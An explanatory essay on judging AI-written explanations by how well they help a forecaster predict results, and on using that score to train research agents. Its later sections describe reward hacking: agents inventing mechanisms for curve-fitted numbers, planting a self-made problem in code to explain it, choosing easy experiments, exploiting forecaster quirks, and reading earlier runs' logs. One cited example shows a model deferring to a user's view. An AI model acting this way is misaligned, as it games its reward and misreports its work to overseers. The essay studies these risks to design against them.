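In most sciences nobody can list all the explanations that fit the evidence, but researchers can do so for a tiny neural network because they can inspect and change every part. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match. They then looked for every explanation that would pass the tests interpretability researchers use.

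One test is to run part of the network, called a circuit, on its own and check whether it gives the right answers. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total for a network that computes a single bit.

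A stricter test uses interventions, as causal scrubbing does. The researchers match the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm to groups of neurons. They then change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. They tried only two algorithms, which compute XOR by different steps, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

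The median number of explanations rose as the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit test and from 8 to 3,700 with the interventions. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question dismissing a quite different explanation because it has one more neuron.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A network can contain several circuits that each compute XOR, so "this circuit is enough to produce the answer" may be true of all 85. The explanations conflict only if each circuit is said to be the way the network works. Removing a circuit to see whether the rest of the network still gives the answer would test that claim. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a causal reason for every part that an explanation leaves out. The disagreement between the two algorithms that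 both passed the interventions is harder to dismiss.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests had few distinct cases to check. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly further beyond four gates. But larger tasks don't necessarily solve the problem. In part of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 circuits that worked.

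In a scoring scheme, thousands of explanations can tie for a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not mind. But an explanation of why a method works is usually meant to guide changes that nobody has tried yet, and tied explanations can predict different results for those changes.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Researchers have scored explanations by prediction at scale since 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) applied the idea to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it. Given only the description, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of other text. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language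 Models* (2024), the score measured how closely the predictions followed the neuron's real activity.

Most descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the summary published with the paper, calls most of those neurons "not very interesting". It also warns that a high-scoring description may fail on unusual text, because it is "simply describing a correlation" between the text and the neuron's activity. The description leaves out both what makes the neuron active and what the neuron does to the rest of the network.

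The score also depended on which test passages were used. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found much lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the passages with the strongest activity. A description can capture the cases where a neuron is most active and miss the rest of its behaviour.

Researchers still use versions of the method. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to sort 20 new examples into active and silent ones. It sorted 86.6 per cent of examples correctly for neurons in a network where few can be active at once, and 66.7 per cent for neurons in an ordinary network of the same width. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

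In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what such scores mean by applying the method to networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers. For each model, they then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Llama 3.1, a separate language model, described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to predict which words would activate them.

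In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. In the smallest models, they scored noticeably lower for the random networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every word entered the network as fresh random noise, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared.

The descriptions of random networks may have been correct. Features in these networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, and "active on the word 'because'" can be a true description that predicts well. A random network still represents different words differently, so there is something in it to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the prediction score didn't reflect this difference.

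Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such score with the score for a randomised network. Like the description baseline in predictive credit, this comparison removes what a description could get without capturing anything the network had learned. In a similar control for research agents, an agent could receive a method whose results had been shuffled among the combinations of switches, and explain why the method works. If graders scored that explanation on the same shuffled results and it did as well as an explanation of the real method, the score would not be measuring knowledge of why the method works.

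## What happens when the score is used as a training reward

Using a score to train an agent is riskier than using it only for evaluation, because the agent learns to do whatever raises the score. Smith, for example, expected that grading the motif-finding agent's predictions would only give it a second number to optimise. But the other rewards available for research agents are poor. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that a coding agent can be rewarded for passing a test suite, but a research agent's goal is better science, and for that "there is nothing to call". Developers can ask a language model to judge the agent's write-up, but the agent controls the write-up more easily than anything else. A reward based on predictions also depends on experimental results, which are harder for the agent to control.

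### One training step

Predictive credit, the fall in a forecaster's error caused by an explanation, needs little change to become a reward:

reward for an explanation = error without it − error with it

One training step would go as follows:

1. The agent finishes a method, and the trainer freezes its code.
2. The agent writes several different explanations of why the method works.
3. A forecaster predicts the result of a held-out experiment from the description alone, then again with each explanation in turn.
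4. Someone runs the experiment.
5. The trainer calculates each explanation's reward and adjusts the agent so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

In the invented example, the regularisation trick added 0.4 points with four times the training data. A forecaster who knew little about such tricks predicted a gain of 1.2 points. Suppose the agent writes four explanations.

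| Explanation | Forecast | Error | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces overfitting | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| It speeds up training | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It adds about 1.2 points | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| It helps the model absorb more data | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Only the last column affects training. The error without an explanation is 0.8 in every row, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts the average. Rewarding forecast accuracy alone would give the same last column. The description baseline is essential for measuring an explanation, but here it doesn't affect what the agent learns.

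The baseline is still useful because it shows whether the explanations help at all. If all four had misled the forecaster, training would have reinforced the least misleading one anyway. The baseline also matters if the agent chooses the experiments, because an agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts could choose experiments whose results anyone can predict.

No published trial seems to have trained a research agent on this reward using experiments that were actually run. Work on research agents mostly uses measured results. *Scientist World* (2026), for instance, builds research environments from published papers and examines how often agents beat the paper's results. The nearest trials train language models to explain their own behaviour, where experiments are much easier to run because each one is only a prompt.

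### Training a model's reasoning to predict its answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that helps a forecaster predict their answers. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it often leaves out what actually decided the answer. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers make pairs of related questions. In most experiments, one question contains a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the other is the same question without it.
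2. The model reasons about and answers both questions.
3. A forecaster reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning.
4. If the forecaster is wrong after reading the reasoning, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to admit the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to make the forecaster right.
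5. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. The quantity that training minimises is, apart from a small constant that prevents numerical errors,

−R log p(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad reasoning and answer))

where p is the probability that the model produces the text. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed the forecaster's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and lower when it made no difference. Here the baseline does affect learning, because it decides which examples get the higher weight.

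In one example, a user who had eaten her husband's last doughnut asked whether this was morally unacceptable and said she thought it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed. Its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, the model gave the same answer but disclosed that it was deferring to her. It reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

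To score how well the reasoning reveals a cue's influence, Hase and Potts use

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A forecaster scores zero if it always predicts that the cue influenced the answer, or if it never does. Training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

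The gains were much smaller on general questions, where a language model wrote the second question by changing the first, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. The forecaster's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and some of that did not come from better reasoning. On two of the four main datasets, the model's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. On the other two, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. General questions brought no gain on MMLU.

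A planted cue is an obvious thing for the model to disclose, but on a general question the model has to predict what information a reader will need. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue to the second question, so that the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue that had not yet appeared. The model often discussed the wrong cue, which did not help the forecaster. A research agent would have a similar problem if someone else chose the held-out experiments and gave the agent no information about what those experiments would test.

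Training also failed to generalise for dissuading cues, which count against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score on persuading cues rose from 34 to 72 per cent. When the researchers trained it on dissuading cues, its score on new questions with the same cues rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, although it had fitted the training examples perfectly. They suggest that this is because language models handle negation badly. If research agents have the same weakness, practice at explaining why a component helps may not teach them to explain why another hurts.

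Much of the method's efficiency comes from the rewriting in step 4. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a score of 78 per cent in two hours. Reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same score, did worse on unseen cues (67 per cent against 81), and lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187. But the rewriting relies on knowing what a good explanation should contain, which is possible here because the researchers planted the cause. Nobody knows this for a new research method. A rewriter could still revise an explanation until the forecaster predicted the known result correctly, but that would be accommodation, which the scheme is meant to avoid.

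### Training on effects found by experiment

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, first samples a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. A second model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs, and a judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

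In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Showing the function without the surrounding program still produced an error rate of about 93 per cent, which ruled out the rest of the code as the cause. Gemma had relied on the usual meanings of "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

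The team used these experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict the effects of prompt edits on their own behaviour. Each training question asked whether an edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The training generalised to new investigations, prompts from an automated testing tool, and planted cues. On the new investigations, both models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts.

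After training on Qwen3-8B's results, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when both were trained on Llama's results. This skill therefore apparently didn't come from a model's access to its own inner workings.

Training the models to write explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a planted cue had decided its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. Among five forecasters of different strengths, the trained models' explanations helped the weak ones and misled the strong ones. The explanations described specific experiments with confidence but were often wrong, and the strong forecasters had already been predicting well from the transcript alone.

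The models learned by imitating the investigator's reports and were not rewarded for improving a forecast, so this is not a failure of the proposed reward. But it shows that the choice of forecaster would matter a great deal, because these explanations would have received a negative reward with a strong forecaster and been reinforced with a weak one.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested three interpretability tools that read a model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits it into labelled features. The table shows how well three forecasters predicted the effects of edits on Gemma with and without each tool. Each score is the chance that a forecaster rates a true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

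| Forecaster | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the forecasts, and two of them clearly harmed Gemini's. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The same tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained models to hide a secret or an odd habit, and an auditor could succeed by noticing a concept that had no reason to be present.

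### Training on explanations of another system

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain the preferences of a reward model, which scores chatbot responses during training. This is closer to the situation of a research agent, which also explains something outside itself. The explainer sees two responses and proposes reasons why one scored higher. Suppose it proposes that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with bulleted lists. The researchers then add a list to the lower-scoring response and remove the list from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first response's score rises and the second's falls. Training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass.

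The team tried three explainers on three reward models, and the pass rate rose in all nine combinations. The rates ranged from 25 to 40 per cent before this training and from 38 to 48 per cent afterwards. This is the best evidence so far that training on executed tests can teach a model to explain another system. But more than half of the explanations still failed, and the test checks only the direction of each change. The explanations also had to describe something that a rewriter could add or remove, so the method is better suited to explaining preferences between texts than, for example, why a training run becomes unstable.

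Rewarding correct predictions doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to reason about which of two research ideas would perform better. Early attempts with reinforcement learning alone produced incomplete reasoning and reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without doing the intended task. The researchers first had to train the model on examples of complete reasoning.

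### Earning the reward without explaining

The easiest shortcut for a research agent is to predict the result without using a mechanism, such as by fitting a curve to its logged runs, and then add a mechanism to the explanation anyway. It might write, for example, "the trick smooths the training process, so expect about 0.5". Forecasters readily copy such numbers. When Ning and colleagues gave their forecaster the exact results of 144 experiments, its forecasts ranked them almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99996.

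A grader can remove the numbers from an explanation before the forecaster reads it. This also removes numbers that belong to the mechanism, such as the 1 in the sublinear transform's 1 + log n, and it leaves in predictions written in words, such as "the gain will roughly halve".

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show that it is hard to hide the answer from forecasters. Their forecasters predicted which label a text classifier would choose, such as the profession of the person in a biography. When the forecasters saw the real label names, they could often do this by classifying the text themselves, so explanations made little difference. When codes such as "Class_0" replaced the names, an "explanation" that only revealed which profession each code stood for beat every real explanation method.

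Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a baseline. For a research agent, the equivalent would be its predicted number without a mechanism, and the mechanism would earn credit only for improving on that forecast. This requires extra forecasts for every explanation, and it gives a true mechanism no credit if the number is already right.

Another shortcut is to choose experiments with obvious results. The baseline gives those almost no credit, but it also encourages the agent to build methods that behave in surprising ways, because the agent earns credit only where the forecaster would otherwise have been wrong. Hase and Potts had a similar problem. Reasoning could be helpful only if the forecaster was wrong without it, which mostly happened when a cue had changed the model's answer. Giving those cases too much weight could therefore teach the model to follow cues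 more often. They chose a weight of 5 partly because it kept their larger models' tendency to follow cues roughly constant.

Having someone else choose the experiments would address both problems. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that could choose them automatically. It builds several models of how an unknown agent learns from rewards and, like EvoSCM, looks for experiments for which the models predict different results. Building plausible rival models takes extra work. The agent being trained also needs to know roughly what to explain, so the grader should announce the kinds of experiments in advance but keep the individual ones secret.

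The chosen experiments should include some that are expected to show no effect, to test whether the agent invents explanations for noise. *TRACE* (2026) trained agents to find which part of a dataset was driving an effect. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for identifying the complete cause raised the share of fully correct answers from 64 to 76 per cent, but in cases with no cause to find, the share fell from 76 to 49 per cent. A research agent could similarly learn to invent a mechanism for a gain that was only noise.

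An agent can also learn to write for one forecaster's quirks. Using several forecasters can reduce this risk, but they may be less independent than they look. Three of the four that Poché and colleagues tested, from different companies, agreed on about 85 per cent of their predictions. It would help to include a strong forecaster and to keep another out of training. If rewards rose but the explanations did not improve the predictions of the forecaster kept out, the agent would probably be exploiting the others. Each extra forecaster increases the number of forecasts needed, and a strong one leaves the agent less credit to earn.

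A more serious problem is that the agent may be able to influence the experiment. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that its stated rules for handling requests would match its responses. The model can improve the match by stating its rules more accurately or by changing its responses to fit them, so they trained one side at a time. Training only the stated rules raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36 to 92 per cent. Training only the responses cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent.

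When a research agent explains its own method, the method's code takes the place of the behaviour being explained. The agent could add a line that halves the learning rate and a "stabiliser" that doubles it again, then correctly predict that training will slow down without the stabiliser. The explanation would be true and could earn credit, but it would be about a problem the agent had created. The trainer can make this less likely by freezing the code before the agent writes the explanation, and by using the credit to train only the explanation's text.

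Someone other than the agent should also run the experiments. This takes time, and the experiments they run may differ from what the agent meant. In CHIVE, a second agent recreated each prompt edit from a written description, and about 90 per cent of the results held up. A description of a training experiment leaves out far more details, so a smaller share would probably hold up.

Finally, the agent may look up the result. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe tests by the British funding agency ARIA in which agents had to discover the laws of five virtual worlds. When old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents tried to read previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent.

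ARIA now isolates each run and restricts what the agent can remember. Rowstron and Chadha also call for audit trails that show which experiment each observation came from. Sealing records prevents an agent from building on earlier work, and it can't remove results that were already in a model's training data. Rewards can also reveal results if the trainer uses the same experiment for many rounds, because the agent can learn the result from which explanations earned the highest rewards.

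### What one reward costs

The resources needed depend mainly on the experiment, because forecasts take little compute. Ning and colleagues planned 3,708 model calls for their 336 experiments, or about 11 each, including the calls that wrote the explanations. A training step would need more. For example, if three forecasters each predict twice with each of eight explanations and twice without one, the step takes 54 forecasts.

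Suppose each forecast requires reading 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writing 500. Karvonen and colleagues paid $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Opus. At those prices, the 54 forecasts would cost about $1.20.

All eight explanations can share one experiment, but a single measurement is too noisy. Suppose the trick's true gain is 0.5 points and the measured gain varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. An explanation that leads to a forecast of 0.7 will beat one that leads to 0.5 whenever the measured gain is above 0.6. This happens 31 per cent of the time with one seed and 16 per cent with an average of four. Each seed requires training the model with and without the trick, so four seeds require eight runs. The table assumes an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) costs $3.

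| Length of one run | Cost of eight runs | Cost of 54 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| One hour | $24 | $1.20 |
| Two days | $1,152 | $1.20 |

Foster and colleagues note that evaluations in advanced research can take days of GPU time, so the last row is realistic for such work. A thousand training steps with evaluations that long would cost more than a million dollars.

Existing trials avoided this expense because their experiments consisted of prompting a model. Hase and Potts offer a small version of their training that costs about $6.25. CHIVE's training data for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 in calls to Opus. It covered 28,330 investigations, each with roughly five to eight experiments. If each experiment had taken one GPU-hour, the dataset would have needed at least 140,000 GPU-hours.

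Replacing the experiment with a prediction can save money. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas, using a second model's estimate of each idea's gain as the reward. The second model bases its estimates on records of real experiments, and each estimate takes one call instead of a training run. This wouldn't work for explanations, because an explanation would earn credit for moving the forecaster's prediction towards the second model's guess even when that guess was wrong. But such estimates could help decide which experiments are worth running.

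The reward adds few runs for any one method. An agent that has used 400 runs to develop a method needs eight more for the reward, an increase of 2 per cent. Most of the runs would go towards developing enough different methods for the agent to learn from.
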